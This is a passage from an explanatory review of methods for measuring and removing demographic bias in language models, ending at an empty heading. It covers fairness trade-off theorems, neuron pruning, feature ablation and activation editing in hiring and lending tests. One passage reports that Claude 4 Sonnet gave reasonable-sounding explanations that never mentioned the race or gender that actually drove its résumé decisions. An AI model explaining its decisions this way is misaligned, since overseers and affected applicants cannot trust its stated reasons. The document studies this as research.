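In practice, erasing an attribute usually removes some useful information too. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) tracks how much is lost as an attribute is gradually removed. The loss was smaller for more capable models, whose representations keep different attributes better separated, so it may shrink as models improve.

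### What even perfect erasure cannot do

Suppose someone solves these problems and makes the bank's representation fully independent of the group. The approval rates are then equal, but the repayment rates are still 60% and 30%. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved that under demographic parity

error₁ + error₂ ≥ |p₁ − p₂|

where p₁ and p₂ are the true rates in the two groups and each error is the share of wrong decisions in a group. The reason is simple counting. If a bank approves a share q of a group in which a share p would repay, then at least |q − p| of the decisions are wrong, even if the bank picks the best applicants.

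| Approval rate in both groups | Lowest possible error, group 1 | Lowest possible error, group 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 0% | 30% |
| 45% | 15% | 15% | 30% |
| 60% | 0% | 30% | 30% |
| 70% | 10% | 40% | 50% |

The error rates must therefore add up to at least 30 percentage points, so at least one group must have an error rate of 15% or more. The theorem applies to every method that produces parity, including erasure.

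This bound does not show that parity would make the bank's model less accurate, because the original model was already wrong about 20% of each group, which adds up to 40 points. The bound matters more as models become more accurate. It also measures error against the recorded outcomes. If employers in the past refused to promote qualified women, a model whose predictions differ from the promotion records may be right. The bound is also no argument against closing a counterfactual gap. When only the seller's name changes, the bicycle is the same, so the true values are equal and the right-hand side is zero.

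Parity also conflicts with equalised odds. If the bank approves the best 45 applicants in each group, it approves 75% of the people in group 1 who would repay and 100% of those in group 2. Among people who would not repay, it approves nobody in group 1 and 21% in group 2. More generally, for two groups and a yes-or-no outcome, He and colleagues prove that if the true rate of the outcome differs between the groups and a representation is independent of the group, no score computed from that representation can both carry information about the outcome and satisfy equalised odds.

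They also measured how erasure affects diagnosis, using chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. A linear detector looked for a collapsed lung, and the attribute to erase was the presence of a chest tube, which reveals earlier treatment. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the others. Erasing the tube with LEACE lowered the detector's score from 0.907 to 0.731, yet among images with the same diagnosis, a reader could still detect the tube with a score of 0.771. A modified version, which removed tube information separately among patients with and without a collapsed lung, raised the detector's score to 0.865 and left the reader's almost unchanged, at 0.767. This version targets the linear part of the condition behind equalised odds, while ordinary LEACE targets the linear part of parity, so a developer has to choose between these aims before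 erasing anything.

Calibration can also conflict with other fairness requirements. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) considers three requirements: calibration within each group, equal average scores across groups for people who have the outcome, and equal average scores across groups for people who do not. It proves that all three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have the same true rate of the outcome. Even meeting them approximately requires being close to one of these two cases. The result applies to human decisions as well as algorithmic ones.

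In the same year, Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gave a formula that makes the conflict easy to see:

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − false negative rate)

Here p is the true rate in a group, and v is the share of positive predictions that are correct. If v is 80% in both of the bank's groups and the bank wrongly refuses 20% of good applicants in each, it must approve 30% of the bad applicants in group 1 but only about 9% of those in group 2.

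Chouldechova used the formula to explain a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether criminal defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants had been labelled high-risk. Defenders of the tool replied that a given score meant about the same risk for both groups. Both claims were correct. The recorded reoffending rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so a tool whose predictions were equally reliable for both groups could not also have equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates. These theorems predate current language models, but they apply to any new model because they are arithmetic about decisions and outcomes.

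### Repairs that need the attribute

Hiding group membership can prevent a repair that would achieve equalised odds. Hardt and colleagues adjust a trained model's decisions without changing the model. Suppose a bank approves applicants with a credit score of at least 600, and this includes 80% of those who would repay in group 1 but only 65% in group 2. The bank could lower the threshold for group 2 until it also approves 80% of those who would repay there. Equalising the false positive rates as well may require some randomness, such as approving a random fraction of the people whose scores fall between two thresholds. Hardt and colleagues prove that, given the best possible score, a rule of this kind is as accurate as any rule that satisfies equalised odds. But the bank has to know each applicant's group to apply it.

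Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, studied methods that use group membership during training to equalise outcomes but do not receive it when making decisions. In a simulated hiring problem, men had about 11 years of experience on average and women about 5, and past employers had hired on experience alone. One method nearly equalised the hiring rates by favouring long hair. It rejected several women with more than 12 years of experience because their hair was short, and it helped some long-haired men. With a separate experience threshold for each group, an employer could instead hire the most experienced women and the most experienced men.

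Lipton and colleagues found a milder form of the same effect in real records of about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme, after adding artificial discrimination against women to the data. The method changed 43 decisions to rejections, including 5 for women whose other details resembled those of male applicants. In concept erasure, developers similarly use group labels to fit the edit, then apply it to everyone without using the labels. The edit may therefore also affect members of the same group unequally, depending on how typical of the group their applications look.

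There is a serious legal case against using the attribute. Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act bars employers from discriminating by race, sex or certain other characteristics, and courts treat decisions explicitly based on these as disparate treatment. Lipton and colleagues favour separate thresholds for each group on technical grounds, but acknowledge that their legality is debated. They also note that methods that don't use the attribute when making decisions fit well with *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a 2009 Supreme Court case about a promotion test for firefighters, because they resemble designing a fair test in advance.

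Whatever American law says, there is a moral objection to separate thresholds, which is that two people with identical applications can receive different answers because of their race or sex. The person who is refused may have gained nothing from any past injustice. Someone can hold that this is wrong even if it makes the group totals more equal. To apply the thresholds, an institution must also collect and keep sensitive information that many applicants would prefer not to give.

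Lipton and colleagues answer part of this objection well. They point out that a blind method that equalises outcomes through hair length or some other proxy still treats people according to their apparent group, and does so less accurately and less openly than if it used the group itself. This counts against blind methods meant to equalise outcomes, but not against an employer who hides the group and accepts whatever gap remains.

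Outcome statistics can't show which approach a case calls for. Hardt and colleagues constructed two situations with identical statistics for the group, the true outcome and the model's score. In one, the model lowers people's scores because of their group. In the other, it uses only their wealth, which differs between the groups and directly affects whether they repay. Most people would judge these situations differently, but no test based on those three quantities can distinguish them. A developer with access to the model can learn more by changing an applicant's name but not their stated wealth, and checking whether the decision changes.

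## What happens to demographic bias when neurons and attention heads are deleted?

If changing only the name in a prompt changes a model's response, the most direct repair is to find the parts of the model that respond to the name and delete them. Ma and colleagues tried this on the purchase prompts described earlier, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an assistant model from Meta with about 8 billion weights. For ten products, including a bicycle, a car and a piano, the model suggested offers that were on average 0.59 standard deviations lower when the seller had a name associated with Black Americans.

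### Deletions for one prompt and for many

Ma and colleagues scored each neuron by multiplying its activation by its outgoing weight and adding up the results over the tokens of the prompt. For an attention head, the score was the largest weight that any later token gave to the name through that head. They averaged the scores over the names in each group, ranked the neurons separately for each group, and deleted

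D = (top 40% for Black-associated names) minus (top 35% for white-associated names)

They took the top 40 attention heads for Black-associated names, except any in the top 5 for white-associated names. They chose these cut-offs after comparing 66 combinations.

This rule selects neurons even when race makes no difference. If the two rankings were identical, D would still contain the 5% of neurons between the cut-offs. So D is large, and many of its neurons may be unrelated to race.

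To see how far a deletion generalises, Ma and colleagues tested three versions of D on the purchase prompts. They built the first from the prompt they tested it on. The second contained only the parts they had selected for all nine of the other products. The third and most general version contained the parts they had selected for every one of nine prompts on other subjects, such as the hourly rate for tax preparation or the time to set aside for skiing.

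| Parts deleted | Gap after deleting neurons | Gap after deleting heads |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.59 | −0.59 |
| Selected on the same prompt | +0.07 | −0.17 |
| Shared by the nine other products | −0.20 | −0.31 |
| Shared by nine prompts on other subjects | −0.37 | −0.57 |

Deleting neurons selected on the same prompt nearly closed the gap. Deleting neurons selected on other subjects closed only 37% of it, and deleting attention heads selected on other subjects closed about 3%.

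A standardised gap can also shrink because the offers vary more. If a $20 difference stays the same while the standard deviation doubles from $40 to $80, the standardised gap shrinks from −0.5 to −0.25. Ma and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with the earth mover's distance, which measures how much one group's distribution of offers would have to shift to match the other's, and found a similar pattern. At least 98% of the pruned models' answers were still prices within the original range. This shows that the models hadn't stopped answering, but it doesn't show whether they could still do other tasks, such as summarising a report.

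They conclude that the model represents racial bias partly as a general concept and partly in ways specific to each context, and that no single "bias neuron" affects every scenario. The table fits this conclusion, but the more general deletions also removed fewer neurons, because a neuron had to appear in nine sets to count as shared. This may explain some of the loss of effect.

The overlap between sets is also hard to interpret, because the overlap expected by chance depends on the size of the product's set. Only 12 to 16% of the neurons selected for a prompt on another subject were also in the set for a given product. If the product's set held 5% of all neurons, chance would produce an overlap of about 5%. The observed figure would then suggest a modest shared component, but it would be about what chance would produce if the set held 15%.

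Ma and colleagues conclude from these results that the law should make companies that use a model for lending or hiring liable for at least part of the harm its bias causes. If bias depends on the context, these companies are better placed to find it than the developer who built the model for general use. Ma and colleagues see support for this in the EU's AI Act, which gives extra duties to those who deploy AI for high-risk purposes. They also discuss *Mobley v. Workday*, an American case in which the court declined to distinguish between software that screens job applicants and human decision-makers.

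The experiment is weak evidence about who should be liable, though it is sensible to expect deployers to test their own use of a model. It shows that one way of choosing neurons generalises poorly in one model. A developer might reduce bias across many contexts by other means, such as further training. Deployers who rent a model over the internet usually can't delete its neurons. The results also cover only two racial groups, signalled by names, and the ten products were those with the largest gaps among 30 candidates.

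### Why a deletion can move bias either way

Martra, Martínez Cámara and Ureña López (2026), in *Fairness Pruning*, deleted far fewer neurons. They wrote pairs of prompts that differ in one word, such as a story about a Christian or a Muslim job applicant, and scored each neuron by

bias score = average over pairs of |mean activation for prompt 1 − mean activation for prompt 2|

They then deleted between 1 and 40 of the highest-scoring neurons in three small models. One of these, Llama-3.2-1B, has 131,072 neurons.

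The effect was measured with BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, which contains 58,492 questions. Each question has three possible answers: one that fits a stereotype, one that goes against it, and "unknown" (*Beyond Bias Scores*, 2025). For example, a question might describe a grandfather and grandson ordering a taxi with an app, and ask which of them found the app difficult. In the ambiguous version, the text doesn't give enough information to answer, so "unknown" is correct. The disambiguated version adds the missing fact.

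Jeong, Ma and Houmansadr (2026), in *Bias Similarity Measurement*, give the formulas for BBQ's bias scores. On disambiguated questions, with S stereotyped answers and A answers against the stereotype, the score is

2 × S/(S + A) − 1

On ambiguous questions, this number is multiplied by the share of questions that the model did not answer with "unknown". With N questions in total, the result simplifies to (S − A)/N. Researchers usually report both scores as percentages, so +100 means that every answer was stereotyped and 0 means no lean in either direction. Martra and colleagues obtained these scores for questions about religion after deleting neurons that react to religion:

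| Model | Neurons deleted | Ambiguous questions | Disambiguated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0 | +5.33% | +3.74% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1 | +5.00% | +4.76% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 5 | +3.67% | +4.63% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 40 | +6.67% | +6.62% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0 | +6.00% | +3.84% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5 | +6.67% | +4.00% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 20 | +1.50% | −1.67% |

In the smaller model, deleting five neurons lowered one score and raised the other, and deleting 40 raised both. In the larger model, deleting five neurons changed little, but deleting 20 cut the ambiguous score by three quarters and shifted the disambiguated score from a bias towards stereotypes to a bias against them.

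The smaller changes may be noise. BBQ has only 600 ambiguous questions about religion, so a fall from 5.33% to 3.67% means the surplus of stereotyped answers shrank from 32 to 22. If a deletion flipped 50 answers at random between the stereotyped and the opposite option, the surplus would typically change by about 14. The larger model's fall from 36 to 9 is harder to explain as noise.

Martra and colleagues attribute the erratic results to the absolute value in their score. The score measures how strongly a neuron reacts to the changed word but not in which direction, so the selected neurons include some that strengthen a stereotype and some that weaken it. Suppose a model's lean towards a stereotype is 5, and four neurons contribute +4, −3, −2 and +1. Deleting them from largest to smallest, ignoring sign, changes the lean from 5 to 1, then to 4, 6 and back to 5. If the signs were known,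 deleting only the two positive contributors would reduce the lean to 0. The two-part toy model, in which deleting either part widened the gap, is a simpler case of the same problem.

Keeping the sign of a neuron's reaction would not be enough to show how the neuron affects the answer, because the effect also depends on its outgoing weights. A neuron that becomes more active for "Muslim" than for "Christian" could make a hostile continuation either more or less likely.

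The neuron that reacted most strongly scored 32% higher for religion than the next neuron. Yet deleting it alone changed the smaller model's overall scores by only +0.12 and −0.07 percentage points, and left five of nine test continuations unchanged. Martra and colleagues infer that the rest of the circuit compensates, but this neuron is in the model's last layer, so no later layer could compensate for its deletion. Either other neurons already had the same effect, or this one reacts strongly to religious words but has little influence on the answers.

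Deleting neurons also improved some of the texts that the models wrote and made others worse. In one prompt, a police officer approaches a Black man at night. The original Llama-3.2-1B continued with the officer threatening to shoot him, but after five neurons were deleted, the officer wanted to search him instead. In another prompt, a Latino family moves into a neighbourhood. The original model continued with a muddled remark about whether the family was Mexican. With the same five neurons deleted, it wrote that the neighbours began to hate the family when they found out the family was not white.

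Martra and colleagues chose these examples to show the range of effects, so they don't show which kind of change was more common. The model also always picked the most probable next token, so a tiny change in probability could change a whole sentence.

The deletions did little harm to general abilities. In four experiments that deleted 5 or 20 neurons from the smaller model, scores on five standard tests averaged 99.49% of their original values. This figure slightly understates the harm, because part of the score on some tests comes from guessing. On a set of science questions, for instance, the score fell by 0.77 points from 37.2%. Guessing would give about 25%, so the model lost about 6% of its advantage over guessing.

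### Choosing neurons by their effect on the answer

A method that takes the direction of the effect into account gave more consistent results. Voria, Openja and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Stereotypes in Pre-trained Transformers*, studied BERT, an older kind of language model that fills in blanks. They collected 1,018 stereotypes and wrote ten sentences for each, with the name of the group left blank. For example, the missing group in a sentence about people accused of lacking work ethic was "young people". They then estimated how much each neuron raised the probability of the stereotyped answer, using a method called integrated gradients:

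attribution = a × (average of ∂P/∂x as x rises from 0 to a)

Here a is the neuron's actual activation, x is the value the researcher sets it to, and P is the probability of the stereotyped answer. The result is positive for a neuron that raises this probability and negative for one that lowers it. The method selected only about one to three neurons per stereotype.

Deleting the selected neurons always made the four original BERT models less confident in the stereotyped answers. Their perplexity, which is higher when a model gives the correct completion a lower probability, rose by roughly 70 to 130%. Versions that Voria and colleagues had fine-tuned for tasks such as detecting rude comments performed almost exactly as before.

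Martra and colleagues attribute the contrast with their own results to the sign, which is probably a large part of the explanation. But the two studies also measured different things. Voria and colleagues selected neurons because they raised the probability of certain answers, so it's not surprising that deleting them lowered it. They did not measure a gap between groups. If a deletion makes "young people" and "old people" less likely by the same proportion in the sentence about work ethic, the model becomes less confident in both answers, but its bias doesn't change.

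Perplexity also rose on prompts about unrelated stereotypes, so the effect was not very selective. In one model it rose almost as much on those prompts as on the targeted ones, with a ratio of 2.03 compared with 2.34.

### Deleting learned features

Since a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, researchers have looked for better units to delete. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that they train to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of learned features:

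h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed direction, each f is the strength of that feature on the current input, and b is a constant. Researchers train the autoencoder to reconstruct h accurately while keeping nearly all the strengths at zero, hoping that each feature will then stand for one recognisable thing, such as legal language or female first names. They ablate a feature by setting its f to zero. Zero is a more natural value for a feature than for a neuron, because most features are already at zero on most inputs.

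Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, used such features in Gemma-2-9B, a model from Google, to see if they could reduce stereotypes without making the model unable to recognise groups. They asked it to assign a race or gender to names, where this information is often real, and to 41 professions, where it is a stereotype. They also asked which level of education each profession requires. For the professions, they measured bias as the distance between the model's answers P and a reference distribution R:

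KL = Σ P(c) log(P(c)/R(c))

For race and gender, the reference distribution gave every group an equal share. If the model calls a profession male in 90% of its answers, its distance from that reference is 0.37, and at 50% the distance is zero. For education, the reference was the actual distribution of qualifications in the United States.

The researchers chose features in several ways, including attribution, which selects the features with the largest estimated effect on the model's answer, and correlation, which selects those that are active when a particular group appears. Ablating features chosen by attribution on the name task reduced gender bias by 6.1% and raised accuracy on names by 0.8%. For race, the same approach reduced bias by 34.2% and lowered accuracy by 2.1%. So the model's stereotypes about professions are at least partly separable from its ability to recognise groups.

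However, the results depended heavily on how Shan and Mueller chose the features. Ablating only the features that both methods had selected could increase race bias by more than 95%. For education, ablating the features chosen by attribution increased bias by 75.5%, while ablating those chosen by correlation reduced it by 30.7%. Without the features, the model fell back on "Bachelor's degree" for many professions, whatever the job required, a failure they call "prior collapse." This can happen when a repair fails the second condition listed earlier, that the model must reach the desired value once the variable is gone. No method worked best for every kind of bias, so a developer would have to test several methods on each kind.

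Another approach is for people to inspect the features and decide which to delete. In 2024, Samuel Marks and colleagues proposed one such method, called SHIFT, and tested it on Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies. They trained a classifier to distinguish nurses from professors using data in which gender predicted profession perfectly. On balanced data, it was right only 63% of the time. After they deleted the features related to gender and retrained the classifier, its accuracy rose to 93%, matching a classifier trained on balanced data.

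*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* argues that this test is too easy. In its experiments, a new classifier trained on the biased data with pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" removed reached 93.7% accuracy, but only 86.5% when it used activations from the same layer as SHIFT. The paper also found that much of SHIFT's success came from deleting the features nearest the input, which mostly track individual words. Before retraining, deleting 10 of these gave 85.6% accuracy, compared with 88.5% for deleting all 55 features in the original experiment.

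One commenter accepted the main point but noted that inspecting features, as SHIFT does, can reveal a misleading pattern nobody suspected, while deleting words requires knowing which words to delete. Bias in Bios can't demonstrate this advantage because everyone already knew gender was the problem. The critique also applies to the purchase prompts, because an application can remove the seller's name before the model reads it. Deleting neurons is worth the trouble mainly when the model needs the name for something else or the group signal is too subtle to edit out of the text.

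### When a better score doesn't mean less bias

Deleting neurons can improve a model's overall bias score while worsening the bias that the deletion targets. When Martra and colleagues deleted 40 religion neurons from Llama-3.2-1B, the score for all ambiguous BBQ questions fell slightly, from 1.70% to 1.63%, but the score for religion rose from 5.33% to 6.67%. The original overall score was low partly because a lean towards stereotypes about religion and age offset a lean against stereotypes about race. A deletion can also affect categories it doesn't target. In Salamandra-2B, a model trained largely on Spanish, deleting five neurons that react to age moved the religion score on a Spanish version of BBQ from −9.72% to −14.81%.

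Even within one category, an ablation can reduce bias for some occupations and increase it for others. Shan and Mueller's ablation for race improved the average by a third and brought the answers for engineers and sheriffs much closer to equal shares, but it moved those for janitors and carpenters further away.

Refusals cause a different problem, because the score for ambiguous BBQ questions mixes how often a model gives an answer other than "unknown" with how strongly those answers lean towards the stereotype. "Unknown" is the right answer to these questions, so a model that always gives it correctly scores zero. Suppose one model answers "unknown" to 540 of 600 questions and gives 50 stereotyped answers and 10 opposite ones. Another never answers "unknown" and gives 320 stereotyped answers and 280 opposite ones. Both score 6.7%, although the first is far more biased when it doesn't answer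 "unknown". A deletion that only made a model answer "unknown" more often would bring its score closer to zero without changing this lean.

Jeong and colleagues compared 30 models and found evidence that "unknown" answers can hide bias. After post-training, many models often chose "unknown" on BBQ. On UnQover, a similar benchmark that offers only two groups to choose from, stereotyped preferences reappeared, especially in small models. Answering "unknown" more often can also raise the bias score. In Llama 3.2 3B, post-training replaced many answers with "unknown", but more of the replaced answers went against stereotypes than followed them, and the average bias score on ambiguous questions rose from 11.95 to 15.71.

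Forcing a model to choose is an artificial test, and declining to guess about a stranger is good behavior. The hidden bias matters when an application requires a choice, such as ranking job applicants. It was probably a smaller problem in the experiments on the two Llama models, which chose "unknown" on only 10% and 7.5% of ambiguous questions before any deletion.

Outside multiple-choice tests, a model can also treat groups differently by refusing to answer. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) asked three models about American and North Korean people with various mental health conditions. Some prompts asked how the model would feel about renting a room to the person. Two of the models never refused. The third, Llama 3.1 8B, refused 43 of 60 of those prompts when the person was North Korean and 20 of 60 when the person was American. On prompts about what action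 to take, such as whether to help with housing, it refused 58 of 60 for North Koreans and 33 of 60 for Americans.

Many audits discard refusals before scoring, so they miss this gap. Kashif and colleagues included the refusals and applied seven automatic measures of bias, but most of these scored polite refusals as harmless or flagged nearly everything. One word-list measure had rated the answers about North Koreans as 2.16 times as biased as those about Americans. With the refusals included, the ratio fell to 1.95, so the model appeared to treat North Koreans better even though it refused more often for them. Another word list detected a difference, but only because it included "can", which matched every "I can't".

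All seven measures score one response at a time, so even more accurate scoring would not reveal a difference in refusal rates between two sets of responses. Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting each group's refusal rate alongside the bias in the remaining answers. For a repair that deletes neurons, this means comparing both numbers before and after the deletion. The price test comes close to this, because Ma and colleagues counted replies without a usable number as failures, and at most 2% of replies failed.

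## Why has less information about race reduced bias in one study and more in another?

Editing a direction in the activations can be more selective than deleting neurons. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (June 2025), Karvonen and Marks used this approach to make several models' hiring decisions almost independent of race. This is the strongest evidence so far for removal. In *Aligned but Blind* (June 2025), Sun, Mao and colleagues reduced a racial bias by adding information about race. The two studies measured different things, so their results need not conflict.

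### Bias in realistic hiring prompts

Karvonen and Marks gave models 111 real résumés from IT workers and asked whether each applicant should get an interview. They changed the names and pronouns so that the same résumé seemed to come from a white or Black man or woman. Every prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate. With nothing else added to the prompt, the four open models they later edited had average racial gaps below 2 percentage points.

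The gaps grew when the prompt described the employer. After Karvonen and Marks added the job's location and text from Meta's careers page, Mistral Small 24B accepted Black applicants at a rate 11.6 percentage points higher than white applicants with the same résumés. The commercial models Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o had gaps of 6 to 9 points.

Whenever a clear gap appeared, it favoured Black applicants and women. Meta's page contains passages about diversity, but the gaps stayed about as large without them. Gao, Jiang and Yan found a similar preference in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), which tested 14 models on about 24,000 pairs of applicants who differed only in name. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, accepted white applicants 2.12 percentage points more often. Every model from 2024 or later either had no significant gap or favoured Black applicants, by up to 3.01 points. Gao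 and colleagues suspect that changes in post-training caused the reversal, but they can't confirm this because they tested only finished models.

The models' explanations did not reveal the bias. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet's decision on 63 résumés depended on the applicant's apparent race and gender, but the model never mentioned either in its written reasoning. For example, it accepted a résumé describing about twenty years of mostly military IT work when the name was "Tamika Williams" and rejected the same résumé when the name was "Todd Baker", giving a reasonable-sounding explanation each time.

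### How affine editing works

Karvonen and Marks then edited the models' activations, using the following steps at each layer:

1. Average the activations over texts about applicants from each group, which gives two vectors, r₁ and r₂.
2. Subtract r₂ from r₁, divide each coordinate by its standard deviation so that a few very large coordinates don't dominate, and scale the result to length 1. This is the direction u.
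3. Find the midpoint between the two groups along u: b = ½(u · r₁ + u · r₂).
4. While the model reads an application, move every activation to that midpoint.

The formula for the last step is

h′ = h − (u · h − b) u

They made this edit for race and for gender, at every token in every layer. The texts in step 1 were invented scenarios from an earlier study, not real résumés, so the experiment also tested whether the directions would work on a new kind of text.

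Suppose the two groups' averages along u at some layer are 6 and 2, so b is 4. Affine editing moves an application at 7 down by 3 and one at 1 up by 3, so both end at 4. Zeroing also makes them equal, but it puts them at 0, where neither group lay. If a later neuron outputs max(0, x − 1) for an application at position x, it originally gave 5 for one group's average and 1 for the other's. It gives 3 for every application after affine editing, but 0 after zeroing, so zeroing removes a baseline that later layers may need.

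This may be what happened in Google's Gemma-3 models. In preliminary tests, zeroing the directions worked in Gemma-2 27B and Mistral but left Gemma-3 unable to give valid answers. Karvonen and Marks note that Gemma-3 has exceptionally large activations, which might explain its sensitivity.

Affine editing worked in all four models. The table shows the lead of Black over white applicants in percentage points, averaged over the four instructions, in prompts with Meta's text. A minus sign means white applicants were ahead. The last column shows the change in score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects.

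| Model | Names, before | Names, after | Colleges, before | Colleges, after | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 2.1 | −0.5 | 2.3 | 0.3 | −0.48 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 10.3 | 0.2 | 7.6 | −2.1 | −3.71 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 3.8 | 0.5 | 2.6 | 1.0 | −1.11 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 11.6 | −0.6 | 7.6 | −1.0 | −0.10 |

For the columns on colleges, Karvonen and Marks left out the names and added a line to each résumé that placed the applicant in the alumni network of either a historically Black college, such as Howard University, or a mostly white one, such as Georgetown. A college can signal other things, such as prestige, but an edit based on names closed most of the gap, which suggests that the models were using the college as a sign of race.

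An employer could not have achieved this by deleting names from résumés. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested 18 models on anonymised résumés and found that the models could still infer ethnicity from the languages an applicant spoke, and gender from hobbies. Résumés that suggested Chinese or Caucasian men did better than those that suggested Malay or Indian women.

The remaining gaps were below 2.5 points on average, but some were larger under individual instructions. Gemma-3 12B still had a gap of 4.5 points for race in one condition and 5.4 points for gender in another. Some of this may be chance, because the study used only 111 résumés.

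The edit also changed how many people got interviews. Before it, Gemma-3 12B accepted about 48% of white applicants and 59% of Black applicants in the Meta prompts. Afterwards it accepted 67% of both. Correcting the bias can't fully explain this rise, because closing the gap alone would have left the rate between 48% and 59%, though Karvonen and Marks attribute changes of this kind mainly to that correction. Mistral's acceptance rate fell to about 33% for both groups, slightly below its original rate for white applicants. An employer would need to readjust the model's strictness after the edit.

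*Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) used a similar hiring test and found that signals of expertise inside the models differed by race and gender even when the decisions did not directly show a difference. This could help explain why bias returned so easily when Karvonen and Marks changed the prompt. With Meta's text, asking the commercial models to explain their reasoning before deciding mostly removed their gaps, but adding an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought the gaps back.

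### Weaker results in smaller models

Two months earlier, Nguyen and Tan (2025) had tried a similar fix with less success in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*. They worked mainly with Gemma 2B, a much smaller model, which favoured white and Asian applicants over Black and Latino applicants for university places and jobs.

They looked for a subspace, a set of many directions, instead of a single direction. To test a candidate subspace, they took two applications and replaced the part of one application's activations in that subspace with the same part from the other. They then checked whether the decision changed as if they had swapped the names, and adjusted the subspace until this worked as often as possible. At the best layers, the decision matched the result of swapping the names about 85% of the time.

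They then either replaced each applicant's position in the subspace with the average over all races or projected the subspace out. Their bias score, which runs from 0 (no difference) to 50, measures how much decisions differ between applicants of four races who have the same qualifications.

| Task | Edit | Bias score | Applicants accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions | None | 13.54 | 55% |
| Admissions | Averaging | 5.75 | 60% |
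| Admissions | Projecting out | 2.60 | 63% |
| Hiring | None | 8.55 | 64% |
| Hiring | Averaging | 5.31 | 67% |
| Hiring | Projecting out | 0.00 | 0% |

Averaging cut the bias score by 57% for admissions and 38% for hiring. Projecting out the race subspace worked better for admissions, but in the hiring task it made the model reject everyone, which results in a perfect bias score. The subspace had 500 of the layer's 2,048 dimensions, so projecting it out removed a lot besides race. Removing 500 random dimensions also made the model reject everyone in both tasks.

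Nguyen and Tan also tested the subspace they found for admissions in new settings. In the hiring task, averaging it reduced the score from 7.28 to 2.67. But when they presented the same admissions information as a bulleted list instead of a paragraph, averaging lowered the acceptance rate from 41% to about 4%. When the profile stated the applicant's race, averaging cut the score from 22.32 to 4.83, but averaging the whole layer worked almost as well, so the improvement may have had little to do with the race subspace. In Llama 3.2 3B, averaging reduced bias by 32% for admissions but failed for hiring, and the subspace did not transfer usefully to new settings.

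Several differences may explain why Karvonen and Marks got better transfer. Their models were at least four times as large. They removed one direction for race instead of hundreds, edited every layer and token instead of only the last token at one layer, and took their directions from varied scenarios instead of a single template. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so it is unclear which matters most.

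Models also appear to represent race in several ways at once. In *Tracing the Latent Threads*, Hu, Li and Gao (2026) found neurons in three models with 7 to 8 billion weights that were associated with group labels, countries, languages or surnames. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B was linked to Chinese surnames, and another to Jamaica and the Caribbean. Reversing the effect of selected neurons changed some biased predictions, but much of the bias remained. A direction learned from names may therefore miss what a model infers from a patient's language or country of birth.

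### When more information about race helped

Sun and colleagues studied word associations in Meta's Llama 3 models. In the implicit version of their test, a prompt lists two words, such as "walkman" and "grenade", and the model has to assign "black" to one and "white" to the other. The bias rate is the share of cases in which the model assigns "black" to the negative word, so 50% is neutral. In the explicit version, the model rates its agreement with a statement that links the words in this way, and the ideal rate is 0%.

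| Llama 3 70B | Explicit bias | Implicit bias |
|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | 49.6% | 64.1% |
| After post-training | 8.1% | 91.4% |

Post-training nearly eliminated the explicit bias but made the implicit bias much worse. Sun and colleagues attribute this to "black" and "white" being words for both colours and races. When they told the post-trained model to treat the words purely as colours, the rate of implicit bias was 93.6%, almost the same as without the instruction. When they replaced the words with names such as "DeShawn" and "Jake", the rate fell to 38.5%.

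They looked for the same pattern inside Llama 3 8B by copying its activations for "black" and "white" into a new prompt that asked whether a word referred to race or colour. With these activations, the post-trained model favoured "color" about as strongly as it did with activations from prompts explicitly about colours. With activations from names, it favoured "race". Before post-training, the model favoured neither answer much when given the activations for "black" and "white".

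Sun and colleagues then made the 8B model treat "black" and "white" as racial terms. They took its activations for the two words from the phrase "Race: black and white" and inserted them into the association test. The implicit bias rate fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. The insertion worked best in early layers and had little or no effect after layer 18 of 32.

Changing the weights had a larger effect. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 431 examples using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. Each example paired an ambiguous sentence about black and white with a reply that treated them as races. The implicit rate fell to 42.4%, slightly past neutral, so the model now gave the negative word to "white" more often than to "black". The 8B model's explicit bias fell from 61.1% to 11.5% when they trained only the early layers, and to 0.5% when they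 trained all of them. But after training all layers, the model failed to give a clear answer in 16.8% of cases, compared with 3.7% after training only the early layers and 0.7% before training.

The fine-tuning taught the model more than which meaning to choose, so it does not test awareness alone. For example, one training reply said that Black and white leaders often face different expectations because of societal biases. A model that learns to talk about discrimination may avoid stereotypes for that reason alone. The activation experiment is better evidence about the effect of awareness, although its effect was smaller and each measurement used only 40 prompts.

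### Why both results can be right

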